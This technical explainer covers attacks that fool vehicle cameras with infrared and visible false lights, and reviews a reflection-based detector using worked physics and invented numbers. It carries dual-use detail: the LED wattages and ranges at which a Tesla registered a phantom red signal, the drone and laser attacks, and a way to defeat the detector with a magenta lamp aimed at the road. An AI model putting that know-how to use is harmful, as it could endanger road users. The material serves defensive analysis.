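# Using reflected light and colour to detect false light sources aimed at vehicle cameras

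## How a camera records a light, and how a false light can deceive it

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance use cameras to read traffic lights, find the tail lamps of the vehicle ahead and recognise road signs. A false light is a light source that someone places or aims so that the camera system misidentifies it as a genuine signal, lamp or object. It may be an ordinary visible lamp, or it may emit near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red (here about 780 to 1,000 nanometres). Almost nobody can see near-infrared light, but silicon image sensors record it.

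Researchers have proposed two software checks for false lights. The reflection test checks whether nearby surfaces, such as the road, reflect the lamp's light as they would with a genuine lamp. The colour test compares the lamp's recorded colour with the colour a genuine lamp should produce on that camera. Both tests depend on how a camera converts light into numbers and what information is lost in the conversion.

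### The infrared traffic light of 2021

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, could not modify a real traffic light on the road, so they fitted infrared light-emitting diodes (LEDs) into a model measuring about 31 by 26 by 14 centimetres and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. The people present saw no light. With less than 15 watts of LEDs, the car registered nothing at any distance. With 20 watts it registered a red traffic signal, and with 30 watts it also displayed a stop line, and the range reached about 10 metres. When the model hung lower than 2.45 metres, the car classified it as an obstacle. The model's small size made no difference, so the researchers concluded that the software did not check a traffic light's dimensions.

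A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds, so the trial is better evidence about slow approaches than about fast ones. The researchers reported a recognised signal and a displayed stop line, but did not measure braking. They worked mainly at night because sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths and made the results unpredictable. They also asked 100 men and 100 women whether they could see infrared lamps. Seven could see light beyond 780 nanometres, and none could see it beyond 900. The attacks mostly used 780 to 850 nanometres, where cameras respond more strongly, so an occasional driver might have noticed a glow.

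In another trial on a Model 3, Wang and colleagues made the car display false vehicles. The Model 3 has three forward cameras behind the windscreen. The researchers blinded two of them with an infrared lamp on a small ground robot and aimed six 3-watt LEDs at the third from a drone. Only one vehicle stood ahead, but the car displayed a saloon, a truck and a pedestrian. The researchers think the software identified the drone's LEDs as rear position lamps. The car gave no warning, because it gave one only when all three forward cameras were blind. In an indoor car park, the researchers also fixed 74 blinking infrared LEDs along the route of a self-driving Lincoln MKZ, which navigated by matching bright points between successive images. Because the LEDs were identical, the car made wrong matches, and it needed six interventions in about 0.27 miles.

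### From the lamp to three numbers

The lens focuses light from a lamp on the sensor. In many cameras, the light then passes through an infrared-cut filter, which blocks near-infrared light, but many vehicle cameras omit this filter to gather more light at night. The light next passes through the colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters with one over each pixel, and reaches the silicon, where photons free electrons. According to the survey *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the sensor converts the charge gathered during a controlled integration time into digital values, and an image signal processor processes those values before any recognition software receives them.

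Silicon responds to infrared because freeing an electron in it takes only about 1.12 electronvolts. Any photon with a wavelength shorter than roughly 1,100 nanometres carries at least that much energy, and one at 850 nanometres carries 1.46 electronvolts. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) gives the useful near-infrared range of typical vehicle sensors as 780 to 1,000 nanometres, with sensitivity peaking locally somewhere between 800 and 900.

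A pixel counts photons without recording their wavelengths. Colour comes only from comparing pixels under different filters. For each channel, the recorded value is a sum over wavelength λ:

R = Σ L(λ) · r(λ)

G = Σ L(λ) · g(λ)

B = Σ L(λ) · b(λ)

Here L(λ) is the light arriving from the lamp at each wavelength, and r, g and b are the sensitivities of the red, green and blue channels. Each sensitivity is itself a product: the transmission of the lens, of the infrared-cut filter if there is one, and of the colour filter, times the response of the silicon. When the camera records the lamp's light on a surface, the reflectance ρ(λ), the fraction of light that the surface sends back, enters as an extra factor:

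R = Σ L(λ) · ρ(λ) · r(λ)

and likewise for G and B. Distance, angle and exposure time scale all three values together, so they alter brightness and leave the ratios alone.

This example applies the formula to infrared, using invented but plausible numbers. The processor's white balance multiplies the red channel by 2, green by 1 and blue by 1.6 so that white objects appear white.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
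|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 630 nm | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity at 850 nm | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Red signal, 100 units at 630 nm | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| Infrared lamp, 250 units at 850 nm | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Red signal after white balance | 160 | 10 | 8 |
| Infrared lamp after white balance | 150 | 70 | 112 |

The infrared lamp appears pinkish magenta. This is its false colour, the visible colour in which a camera shows near-infrared light. Wang and colleagues attribute the magenta to infrared being close to red, which explains the red in it but not the blue. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that fits better. Colour filters are imperfect, so infrared leaks through all of them, and the resulting colour depends on how much each filter leaks. The paper lists purple, magenta and even orange as results. An infrared-cut filter that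 passed one per cent of the light at 850 nanometres would reduce the lamp's values in the table to about 1.

Vehicle cameras use different arrangements of colour filters. The usual array, RGGB, repeats a block of one red, two green and one blue filter. Carmakers have also used RCCC (one red filter and three clear ones) and RCCB (one red, two clear, one blue), whose clear pixels admit more light at night. The arrangement affects how well a camera can distinguish infrared from red light. An RCCC camera can compare only red and clear readings. White light gives a much lower reading under the red filter than under the clear one, while deep red light gives nearly equal readings. Infrared that passes the red filter freely also gives nearly equal readings, so the camera has little or no way to tell an infrared lamp from a red one. An RCCB camera also has blue pixels, which stay almost dark under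 a red lamp but not under an infrared one.

Sources disagree about which colour filter array the attacked Tesla had. Wang and colleagues say its front and side cameras used RCCB, but a comparison published by the news site Electrek gives RCCC for cars of that hardware generation. If Electrek is right, a colour test would have had almost no colour information to use on the car that made the attack known.

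Tesla has since changed its cameras. Tesla North's *Tesla Might Be Swapping Cameras* (2025) dates the switch to Sony IMX963 sensors to early 2023 and reports signs in the car's software of another sensor to come. Electrek lists an RGGB array for the newer generation, the type that Wang and colleagues credited with the best colour accuracy. Neither report establishes whether the newer cars block infrared, and Sato and colleagues remark that manufacturers seldom disclose this. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, state that modern vehicles often lack infrared filters, and name Mobileye and Mercedes among the makers of infrared-sensitive systems. For the Model 3, however, both they and Sato and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, so all three publications rely on the same observation of one older car. Kühr and colleagues used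 a camera module without a filter and tested no commercial vehicle. Whether a current Tesla would register the same lamp as a red signal therefore remains an open question.

### Saturation and exposure

The formula holds only until the pixel reaches its maximum value, which is 255 in an image with 8 bits per channel. The pixel is then saturated, and further light does not change its value. If the infrared lamp in the table were four times as strong, all three channels would reach 255 and the lamp would appear white. A genuine red signal keeps its colour at higher strengths, but at thirty times the strength its values would be 255, 255 and 240, which is practically white. Colour then remains only at the edge of the lamp, where less light falls. Kühr and colleagues found this pattern around their infrared LEDs. Every channel was at its maximum in the core, and close to the core very high values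 were more common in red and blue than in green.

How soon a lamp saturates the camera's pixels depends on automatic exposure. The camera lengthens its exposure or amplifies the signal in a dark scene and does the reverse in a bright one, so the same lamp produces different pixel values at noon and at midnight. Sato and colleagues measured this indoors with an infrared laser spot on a sign. As they raised the room light, the spot's effect on the pixel values shrank with the logarithm of the illuminance (the visible light falling on a unit area, in lux). In night trials by Kühr and colleagues, the glare around the LEDs grew because the camera had adjusted to the dark.

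The two checks need different exposures. An exposure long enough to record a faint patch of red light on the asphalt will probably saturate the lamp itself, and one short enough to preserve the lamp's colour may leave the road black. Cameras with high dynamic range, a large ratio between the brightest and darkest light they can record at once, reduce this problem. Electrek reports a dynamic range of about 110 decibels (roughly 300,000 to 1) for Tesla's older cameras and more than 120 decibels (roughly 1,000,000 to 1) for the newer ones.

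### A lamp, a beam or a projection

Attacks with light reach the camera in three ways, and the difference decides whether the reflection test has any purchase.

A lamp in the scene can imitate a signal or a vehicle light, as the model traffic light did in 2021. Because the lamp has a position, software can work out which surfaces a genuine lamp there would illuminate, then check those surfaces for its light. Wang and colleagues proposed this kind of detector alongside their attack.

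An attacker can also aim a beam directly into the lens. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) describes a laser attack by Yan and colleagues that makes a camera record a red light as green, or green as red. The attack exploits the rolling shutter, which exposes the image line by line, and the attacker has to track the moving car and keep in time with its camera. The laser light striking the sensor produces coloured stripes in the image, so there need not be a lamp at the corresponding place in the street. A missing reflection on the road therefore proves little, especially as the genuine traffic light is still shining. A beam can also simply blind the camera. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, leaves out jamming, which blocks a sensor's data without replacing it, partly because it is generally easy to detect.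 However, the Model 3 gave no warning when two of three cameras were blinded, which suggests some caution about that claim.

In the remaining case, the attacker shines light onto a sign or a road. Sato and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at stop signs and speed-limit signs until recognition software misread them. Zimmer and colleagues did something similar for less than 50 dollars, using an infrared torch and a printed transparent film. In these attacks, the camera records light reflected from the sign. Traffic signs are not expected to light up the road, so the lack of a glow there does not reveal the attack. For this reason, Sato and colleagues say that the defence of Wang and colleagues cannot detect their attack. The colour test may still apply, since the altered patch has a false colour.

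Some attacks fall between these cases. Kühr and colleagues mounted a spinning bar of infrared LEDs in front of traffic signs, which appears in the camera's image as a glowing disc over the sign. The lamp is physically present, but it looks like part of the sign rather than a light, so software that examines only traffic signals and vehicle lamps would miss it.

### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each light a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of false lights, or of attacked images, that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine lights, or of unattacked images, that it wrongly flags. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate.

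Suppose a detector gives four false lights the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five genuine lights the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Alarm at or above | False lights flagged | True positive rate | Genuine lights flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The AUC summarises a detector's performance in one number. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate for every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen false light scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the false light scores higher in 17, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Curves of different shapes can have the same AUC, so the AUC alone is not enough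 to work out how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

Published rates also depend on the test conditions. Sato and colleagues tested a detector for infrared laser spots on 75 attacked and 75 unattacked images by day, and on the same number of each at night. By day it flagged 72 of the attacked images (96%) and 2 of the unattacked ones (2.7%). At night it flagged 69 (92%) and 5 (6.7%). The paper's abstract combines the 96% from the daytime test with the 6.7% from the night test.

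## A detector that looks for a lamp's light on the road

The detector by Wang and colleagues is the main example of the reflection test. It uses images the car's camera already records and needs no new hardware. For each red lamp in view, it either lets automated driving continue or alerts the driver. Wang and colleagues preferred software to infrared-cut filters partly because of the filters' cost.

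### The wall experiment

The detector relies on the researchers' argument that surfaces absorb more infrared than visible light, so a camera may record an infrared lamp directly but record none of its light on the objects around it.

To show this, they shone two lamps at a white wall and a green wall and photographed the walls with a Sony IMX689 sensor. One lamp gave visible magenta light, to match the false colour that infrared has in camera images, and the other gave infrared light at 850 nanometres. In the photographs, the magenta light appeared on both walls, and its colour changed with the colour of the wall. Under the infrared lamp, both walls kept their ordinary colour and no lit patch appeared.

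Magenta was a sensible choice, because the two lamps then look alike to the camera and differ only in their effect on the wall. However, the evidence is photographs without measurements. Wang and colleagues do not give the power of either lamp, the distance to the wall or the exposure, or say whether the camera had an infrared-cut filter. A filter alone could produce the same pictures. Suppose the infrared lamp would give a pixel value of 50,000 if pixels had no maximum, and its patch on the wall would give 60. A filter that passes one per cent of the infrared reduces these values to 500 and 0.6. The lamp still saturates its pixels, while the patch disappears, however well the wall reflects infrared. Kühr and colleagues also saw infrared reflections around their LEDs with an unfiltered camera, which is a direct reason to doubt the claim.

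### Finding the lamps that look red

The first part of the detector finds light sources with a small convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from labelled images. The researchers trained a network instead of writing fixed rules because traffic lights may hang above the road or stand on posts, and they look different from different angles.

The network has a single convolution layer, which slides 32 small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map showing where its pattern occurs. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so moving the lamp a few pixels barely changes the result. The next layer sets negative values to zero. The network then puts all the values in one list, combines them in a dense layer and converts the result into probabilities for "light source" and "no light source".

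The detector then applies a colour threshold. It sends only lamps close to red, including magenta, to the next stage and treats all others as legitimate. This saves work, but the detector misses a false green light. An infrared lamp strong enough to saturate its pixels could also go unexamined, because its centre would look white. The researchers do not explain whether the software measures the centre of a lamp or the coloured rim around it.

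The kinds of lamp that the network can find are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe its task as recognising traffic lights, and they do not report how the detector performed against the LEDs on their drone or in the car park.

### Choosing a surface

The second part looks for reflected light. It first excludes vehicles, because most car paint is acrylic enamel or urethane, which reflect infrared. YOLOv5, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects and names them, finds the vehicles. A second colour threshold also removes bright objects, because bright silver reflects a little infrared at close range.

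These exclusions prevent two errors. A red glint on a car door might be mistaken for a lamp, so the detector ignores it. The door would also be a poor test surface, because an infrared lamp could leave a visible patch there and appear genuine. But genuine tail lamps also sit on painted bodywork, and the researchers do not explain how the filter separates a tail lamp from a glint beside it.

The detector next rules out smooth objects such as road signs and mirrors. A mirror would show an image of the lamp itself, whatever the wavelength. The detector selects the road from the remaining surfaces whenever it can, because the road's position, colour and area are easy to identify. The researchers state that concrete and asphalt absorb infrared and reflect visible red light. They support this only with the photographs of the two walls and report no measurement on a road.

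### Matching patches to lamps

The detector uses a brightness threshold to decide which area of the road surface counts as a reflection. The threshold varies with the position of the lamp, which the first part of the detector has already found. Wang and colleagues give no formula or values for the threshold.

Several red lamps may reach this stage together, so the detector matches each patch to a lamp by comparing their colours and intensities. The researchers observed that a camera records red lamps in slightly different shades, such as crimson, magenta and maroon, which they attribute to the car's position, distance and viewing angle. However, those factors should mainly change a lamp's brightness, so two signals of the same make at one junction may have almost the same colour. The road also tints the light it reflects, so the detector has to allow for some difference between lamp and patch,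 which makes similar lamps harder to tell apart.

A lamp with a matching patch counts as genuine. Any lamp left over counts as infrared, and the detector can alert the driver.

Research on a different problem shows how hard such patches are to find. Saralajew, Ohnemus and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, wanted to detect oncoming cars before they came into view, from the light of their headlamps on guardrails and other surfaces. For *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), they labelled 59,746 greyscale images from 346 night scenes on rural roads. They also asked seven experts to draw boxes around one reflection throughout a scene, then compared each box with the average of all seven. The median overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover) was only 59.4 per cent. A follow-up paper, *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver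 Assistance Systems* (2021), describes such reflections as too fuzzy and weak for anyone to box objectively.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried a brightness threshold that adapts to the surrounding pixels. It found 69 per cent of the headlamps and reflections that people had marked in the test images. It missed those that stood out too little from their surroundings, and it often merged neighbouring lights into one. Two versions of YOLOv5, trained on boxes from this method, found 66 and 68 per cent, and almost everything they marked was a real light or reflection.

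Missed reflections are the harmful kind of error for the detector of Wang and colleagues, because each one can cause it to flag a genuine lamp as a suspected attack. The comparison is imperfect because the Porsche images had no colour, which might have helped to separate the lights. On the other hand, headlamps are meant to light up the road, unlike a red signal.

### Two red lamps at a dark junction

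An imagined scene shows how the steps fit together. A car approaches a junction at night on dry asphalt. A real red signal hangs on the left, and on the right an attacker has placed an infrared lamp in a dummy housing. A white street lamp stands behind them, and a silver car at the kerb has a red glint on its door. The pixel values for the two red lamps come from the earlier example. All the values and thresholds are invented.

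The network marks all four as light sources. The colour threshold then requires red to make up at least 40 per cent of the sum of the three channels.

| Light | Red, green, blue | Red's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine red signal | 160, 10, 8 | 90% | Goes on |
| Infrared lamp | 150, 70, 112 | 45% | Goes on |
| Red glint on silver car | 90, 20, 18 | 70% | Goes on |
| White street lamp | 200, 190, 170 | 36% | Ignored as legitimate |

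A threshold of 50 per cent would exclude the infrared lamp along with the street lamp, so the detector would never test it. A threshold of 40 per cent would also exclude the infrared lamp if that lamp were strong enough to saturate all three channels, because red's share would then be 33 per cent.

YOLOv5 now draws a box around the silver car. The detector discards the glint, excludes the bodywork and a nearby road sign as test surfaces, and uses the asphalt instead.

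The asphalt has the values 12, 12, 12 where neither lamp reaches it. Near the genuine signal it has 26, 13, 13, so the signal adds 14, 1 and 1. The threshold at this position is 8 extra units of red, so the detector finds a patch. Assuming the asphalt absorbs almost all the infrared, its values near the infrared lamp are 13, 12, 13. One extra unit of red is far below the threshold, so the detector finds no patch there.

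One patch and two lamps remain. Red makes up 88 per cent of the light added to the asphalt, close to the genuine signal's 90 per cent and far from the infrared lamp's 45 per cent, so the detector assigns the patch to the signal. The infrared lamp has no matching patch, so the driver receives an alert.

This correct result depends on the asphalt reflecting infrared less well than red. If it reflected both equally well, the infrared lamp would add 13, 6 and 10 units. The detector would then find a second patch, with a red share of 45 per cent, match it to the infrared lamp and accept the lamp as genuine.

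Other changes to the scene also lead to errors, even if the asphalt does absorb infrared:

| Lamp and circumstances | Extra red on the road | Detector's verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signal, with a lorry standing on the lit patch | 0 | Infrared | False alarm |
| Genuine signal at dusk, with a third of the exposure | 5 | Infrared | False alarm |
| Visible red lamp in a dummy housing | 14 | Genuine | Missed false light |
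| Infrared lamp, with a small magenta lamp aimed at the road | 10 | Genuine | Missed false light |

The whole approach is limited against a visible red lamp, because the detector separates infrared lamps from visible ones and a false light can be either. Wang and colleagues set out to stop an attack that drivers cannot see. They assumed that drivers would notice a visible one, which does not hold for a driverless car.

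The magenta lamp in the last row represents an attacker who knows how the detector works. The patch of coloured light on the asphalt could be faint, and a person who noticed it might not find it suspicious. The researchers did not test their detector against such an attacker.

### Training data and results

The researchers trained both the light finder and YOLOv5 on the *Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset*, the KITTI dataset (widely used in research on self-driving cars), and their own recordings from a city centre and an indoor car park.

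The Bosch collection contains 13,427 images with about 24,000 labelled traffic lights, taken with a camera that had an RCCB filter array. Wang and colleagues call it the "Bosch Night dataset", but the published description lists city streets, suburban roads, roadworks, light rain and strong changes in illumination, and does not mention night. Night images matter here because the attacks took place mainly in the dark. Neither public collection was made to study infrared attacks, so the examples of infrared lamps presumably came from the researchers' own recordings. The researchers do not say how many images those recordings contained.

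The reported AUC is 0.99 for the light finder, 0.99 for the filter that excludes materials and colours, and 0.82 for the complete detector. The first two figures measure how well the software recognises lights and unsuitable objects. Only the third measures how well it tells an infrared lamp from a visible one, which is the detector's purpose. Since the early steps make almost no errors, most of the complete detector's errors probably occur when the software has to find a faint patch of light on the road and match it.

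The researchers' explanation agrees with this. They used several thresholds to select the reflecting surface, but the light at night was complex and hard to predict, and interference from other lights was severe even on the road. They thought more advanced deep learning might choose the surface better, but rejected it as too slow for real-time use in a car. The work on headlamps suggests this was too pessimistic. Saralajew and colleagues combined an adaptive threshold with a small neural network and ran it in a test car at more than 18 images per second. That speed meant missing more lights, and this version found only 54 per cent of those marked.

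Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider 0.82 sufficient to make a driver aware of a possible attack. They report no trial with drivers to support this, and they do not say what threshold the detector should use, so the number of false alarms a driver would face is unknown. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat repeated, unexplained warnings as a form of attack because they confuse and annoy the driver. Frequent false alarms from the detector would have the same effect.

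The researchers are more cautious in their discussion of defences, where they concede that the software is highly sensitive to lighting, materials and weather, and that an infrared-cut filter would be more robust. The results do not show how large this sensitivity is, because they give a single curve for the complete detector, without separating dry roads from wet ones, near lamps from distant ones, or traffic signals from tail lamps. The researchers also leave out the size of the test set, the share of infrared lamps in it and the time the detector needs for each image. They do not mention combining successive images, which might have recovered a patch that a passing car briefly hid.

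### What a missing patch proves

The last step of the workflow classifies the lamp as infrared if the detector found no solid reflection. A missing reflection therefore counts as proof of an attack, although a genuine lamp may leave no visible patch because it is too far away, too weak or too well shielded.

How much a missing patch should count depends on how often it occurs with each kind of lamp. The ratio of the two rates expresses this:

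likelihood ratio = P(no patch | infrared lamp) / P(no patch | genuine lamp)

Suppose the detector finds no patch for 90 per cent of infrared lamps and 25 per cent of genuine red lamps. A missing patch then multiplies the prior odds that the lamp is infrared by 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. It would prove the lamp is infrared only if the detector found a patch for every genuine lamp.

The earlier steps also affect the result. Suppose the network finds 95 per cent of red lamps of either kind, and the colour threshold passes 95 per cent of those. The complete detector then flags 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 81 per cent of infrared lamps and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25 = 23 per cent of genuine red ones. If straight lines join this one point to the corners of the graph, the area under them is (1 + 0.81 − 0.23) / 2 = 0.79. These rates are invented, and many other combinations would give a similar area, but they show that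 the published area of 0.82 is compatible with a detector that misses the patch from one in four genuine lamps.

The ratio also changes from scene to scene. When a lorry covers the asphalt near a signal, no lamp of either kind can leave a patch there. Both rates are then 100 per cent and the ratio is 1, so the missing patch does not help to tell the two kinds apart. The detector cannot report this because its workflow has no outcome for a lamp it could not test.

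### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication or an improved version of the detector. Sato and colleagues argued that it could not detect their attack on signs, but they did not run it. Zimmer and colleagues cited the 2021 paper for its attack and tested other defences, including smoothing the image and training the recognition software on attacked examples. Kühr and colleagues turned instead to the lamp's colour and infrared-cut filters.

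*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 42 papers on camera security, lists the infrared attack among those published with a proposed defence. The survey gives the attack the highest of its five risk ratings, partly because an attacker needs no inside knowledge of the car. It reports no new test of the detector, so the AUC of 0.82 still comes from one experiment by the detector's designers.

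## When a genuine lamp should leave a visible reflection

A missing patch of reflected light is evidence that a lamp is false only where a genuine lamp would have left a visible patch. Whether it would have depends on how much light the lamp sends towards the road, how much other light falls there, and how well the camera can distinguish the two. Software can estimate all three before it looks for the patch.

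### From the signal to the road

Manufacturers give a signal's strength in candela, the unit for the light a lamp sends in one particular direction. The illuminance that the signal produces at a point on the road is

E = I · cos θ / d²

Here I is the lamp's intensity in candela towards that point, d is the distance in metres from the lamp to the point, and θ is the angle between the arriving light and a line perpendicular to the road. On a flat road, cos θ equals the lamp's height h divided by d, so E = I · h / d³.

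Suppose a signal hangs 5 metres above the road and the point lies 20 metres in front of it. Then d² = 5² + 20² = 425, d = 20.6 and cos θ = 5 / 20.6 = 0.243. An intensity of 100 candela produces 100 × 0.243 / 425 = 0.057 lux. Street lighting on a main road might supply 10 lux, and bright daylight 50,000 lux.

Catalogues usually list much more than 100 candela. Dialight's *Long Life ITE Compliant LED Traffic Signal Module Performance Specifications* gives minimum peak intensities of 365 candela for a 12-inch (300-millimetre) red signal, 475 for green and 910 for yellow. Dahua (2022) advertises 800 to 1,300 candela. But these figures apply near the centre of the beam, which points at approaching drivers. The point on the road in the example is 14 degrees below horizontal, where the beam is much weaker.

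Dialight's *Hi-Flux LED Expanded View 435 Series Traffic Signals* lists the minimum intensity of a red signal at several downward angles. The table shows where light at each angle meets the road from a lamp 5 metres up. The last column is for comparison and is based on a lamp that emits 339 candela in every direction.

| Angle below horizontal | Distance along the road | Minimum intensity | Illuminance on the road | Same, with 339 cd everywhere |
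|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 115 m | 339 cd | 0.001 lux | 0.001 lux |
| 7.5° | 38 m | 226 cd | 0.020 lux | 0.030 lux |
| 12.5° | 23 m | 50 cd | 0.020 lux | 0.138 lux |
| 17.5° | 16 m | 22 cd | 0.024 lux | 0.369 lux |

From 16 to 38 metres, the shaped beam lights the road almost evenly, at about 0.02 lux. Interpolation gives 41 candela, or 0.024 lux, at the 20-metre point. The beam is weaker towards nearer points on the road, which roughly cancels the effect of the shorter distance, so there is no bright pool under the signal for software to look for.

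Real signals can far exceed the minimum. Ledtronics' *CALTRANS LED Test Data Sheet* records 392 to 399 candela at 12.5 degrees down, where the specification required 119. Judging by the required values, this was probably a green signal. A red signal that exceeded its minimum by the same factor would send about 140 candela towards the 20-metre point, so 100 is a reasonable round figure.

Signals also fade with age. The specifications, from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a US professional body, set minimums for signals in service as well as new ones. The Louisiana Transportation Research Center spent five years on a project to develop a way of judging when LED signals begin to fall below those minimums. Some signals may also dim at night. ITE's *Pedestrian Traffic Control Signal Indications* (2004) allows pedestrian signals to dim to 30 per cent of the required minimum. A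 vehicle signal that dimmed as far would send only about 12 candela towards the 20-metre point.

Software therefore has to work with a range of intensities. It cannot measure the lamp's intensity directly from the image, because the lamp usually saturates its pixels and the image shows only the light sent towards the camera.

### From the road to the pixel

A matt surface scatters light evenly in all directions. Its luminance, the brightness that a camera sees, is

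L = ρ · E / π

in candela per square metre, where ρ is the reflectance. If asphalt reflects 10 per cent, 10 lux of street lighting gives the road a luminance of 0.32, and the signal adds 0.0018. The reflectance cancels out of the comparison, so the signal brightens the road by 0.57 per cent, whatever the asphalt is like.

A red pixel records a larger contrast than this because lux weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is low for deep red, and because the red filter blocks most of the white street light. One lux of red light at 625 nanometres delivers about 14,000 photons per square micrometre per second, while one lux of white light delivers about 2,800 in the band that the red filter passes. The signal therefore adds about 2.9 per cent in the red channel.

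The amount of light the pixel collects also depends on the lens. The illuminance on the sensor is

E_sensor = π · L · T / (4 · N²)

where T is the transmission of the lens and N its f-number. Take a plausible camera with T = 0.9, N = 1.6, pixels 3 micrometres across and an exposure of 1/30 second, and suppose that 60 per cent of the photons at a red pixel free an electron. The street-lit asphalt then yields about 44 electrons in each red pixel, and the signal adds 1.3.

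Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects n electrons on average varies by about √n from image to image. The sensor's circuits add perhaps 2 electrons of noise. Under street lighting the total noise is about 7 electrons, five times the signal from the reflected patch. If the camera's night setting saturates at 500 electrons, each of the 255 brightness steps represents about 2 electrons, so the patch adds less than one step of brightness.

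Software can still detect a faint patch of reflected light by averaging pixels. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 50-degree view, a ten-metre stretch of lane 30 metres ahead covers about 800 red pixels, and averaging them reduces random noise by a factor of √800, or about 28. This works even when the patch changes the brightness by less than one step in pixel value, because noise pushes some of the pixels over the rounding boundary. Image compression could destroy this effect.

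On an unlit road, the car's own headlamps supply most of the other light. A headlamp 0.65 metres high that sends 10,000 candela towards a point 30 metres ahead produces 10,000 × 0.65 / 30³ = 0.24 lux there. The next table compares the three conditions for a signal that sends 100 candela towards the road. In daylight the camera shortens its exposure, in this example until the asphalt yields 2,500 electrons.

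| Other light on the road | Electrons from the road | Added by the signal | Increase | Noise in one pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio over 800 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, 50,000 lux | 2,500 | 0.015 | 0.0006% | 50 | 0.008 |
| Street lighting, 10 lux | 44 | 1.3 | 2.9% | 7 | 5 |
| Own headlamps, 0.24 lux | 1.1 | 1.3 | 120% | 2.5 | 15 |

The reflection test cannot work on traffic signals in daylight, because the camera would need to average about 12 million red pixels for the patch's signal to equal the noise.

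The unlit road is the only case where the signal changes the asphalt as much as in the imagined junction scene, where red rose from 12 to 26. Even there, the camera would have to amplify each electron to about 11 units to reach values that high, and the noise in a single pixel would then be about 27 units. The road may also be dark only briefly. The Federal Highway Administration measured light at the driver's eye on a divided highway at night, and recorded 0.1 to 1.3 lux on a dark stretch and peaks of 3.5 to 5.7 lux from oncoming headlamps. These readings do not measure the light on the road, but a camera behind the windscreen receives similar glare.

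Tail lamps are far weaker than signals but much closer to the road. A tail lamp 0.8 metres high that sends 5 candela towards a point 2 metres behind the car produces 0.4 lux there, seven times as much as the signal does in the example. The reflection test should therefore work better on false tail lamps than on false signals, provided the camera can see the road behind the lamp.

### Wet roads

The calculation is different on a wet road because a smooth film of water acts as a mirror. The camera sees an image of the lamp directly below the real one, and the brightness of that image does not fall with the square of the distance.

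Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres high and 50 metres from the signal. The light meets the water about 10 metres in front of the car, at 7 degrees to the surface, and still water reflects about 46 per cent of it. A red signal of minimum intensity sends about 233 candela in that direction from a disc of 0.07 square metres, so its luminance is 3,300 candela per square metre. The mirror image has a luminance of about 1,500, nearly 5,000 times that of street-lit asphalt. Rough asphalt spreads the image into a long streak, but even over 100 times the area, the streak would be almost 50 times as bright as the surrounding road.

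On a wet road, reflections are therefore easy to find but almost worthless as evidence against infrared lamps. The mirror image forms at the surface of the water and hardly depends on the asphalt. At such a shallow angle, water reflects near infrared about as well as red light, so an infrared lamp would leave a streak too. Software could ignore streaks and look only for the matt patch, but wet asphalt is darker than dry asphalt, which makes that patch even fainter.

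### The value of a missing patch

The calculation of electrons and noise can give both rates in the likelihood ratio, one for infrared lamps and one for genuine lamps, once it includes two further sources of error.

Asphalt is uneven. Repairs, stains and the gaps between street lamps change its brightness, and averaging more pixels does not remove these differences. Suppose they leave an uncertainty of 5 per cent in what the road would look like without the lamp. Under street lighting that is 2.2 electrons, more than the signal adds. The strength of the evidence is then

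s = electrons added by the lamp / total uncertainty

where the total uncertainty combines the unevenness with the remaining random noise. It gives s = 1.3 / 2.2 = 0.6 under street lighting and s = 1.3 / 0.10 = 12 on the unlit road.

A patch can also be missing because a lorry covers it or because the software looks in the wrong place. Suppose this happens in 10 per cent of cases. If the detector reports a patch whenever the brightness exceeds its prediction for the bare road by twice the uncertainty, the chance of finding none is

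P(no patch) = 0.1 + 0.9 · Φ(2 − s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The calculation for dry roads assumes that an infrared lamp adds nothing measurable, which favours the test, so s = 0 for that lamp. The unevenness and the 10 per cent are invented.

| Scene | No patch, genuine lamp | No patch, infrared lamp | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, 100 cd towards the road | 98% | 98% | 1.0 |
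| Street lighting, 100 cd | 93% | 98% | 1.05 |
| Unlit road, 100 cd | 10% | 98% | 9.8 |
| Unlit road, beam with only 5 cd downwards | 92% | 98% | 1.07 |
| Wet road, streak counts as a patch | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

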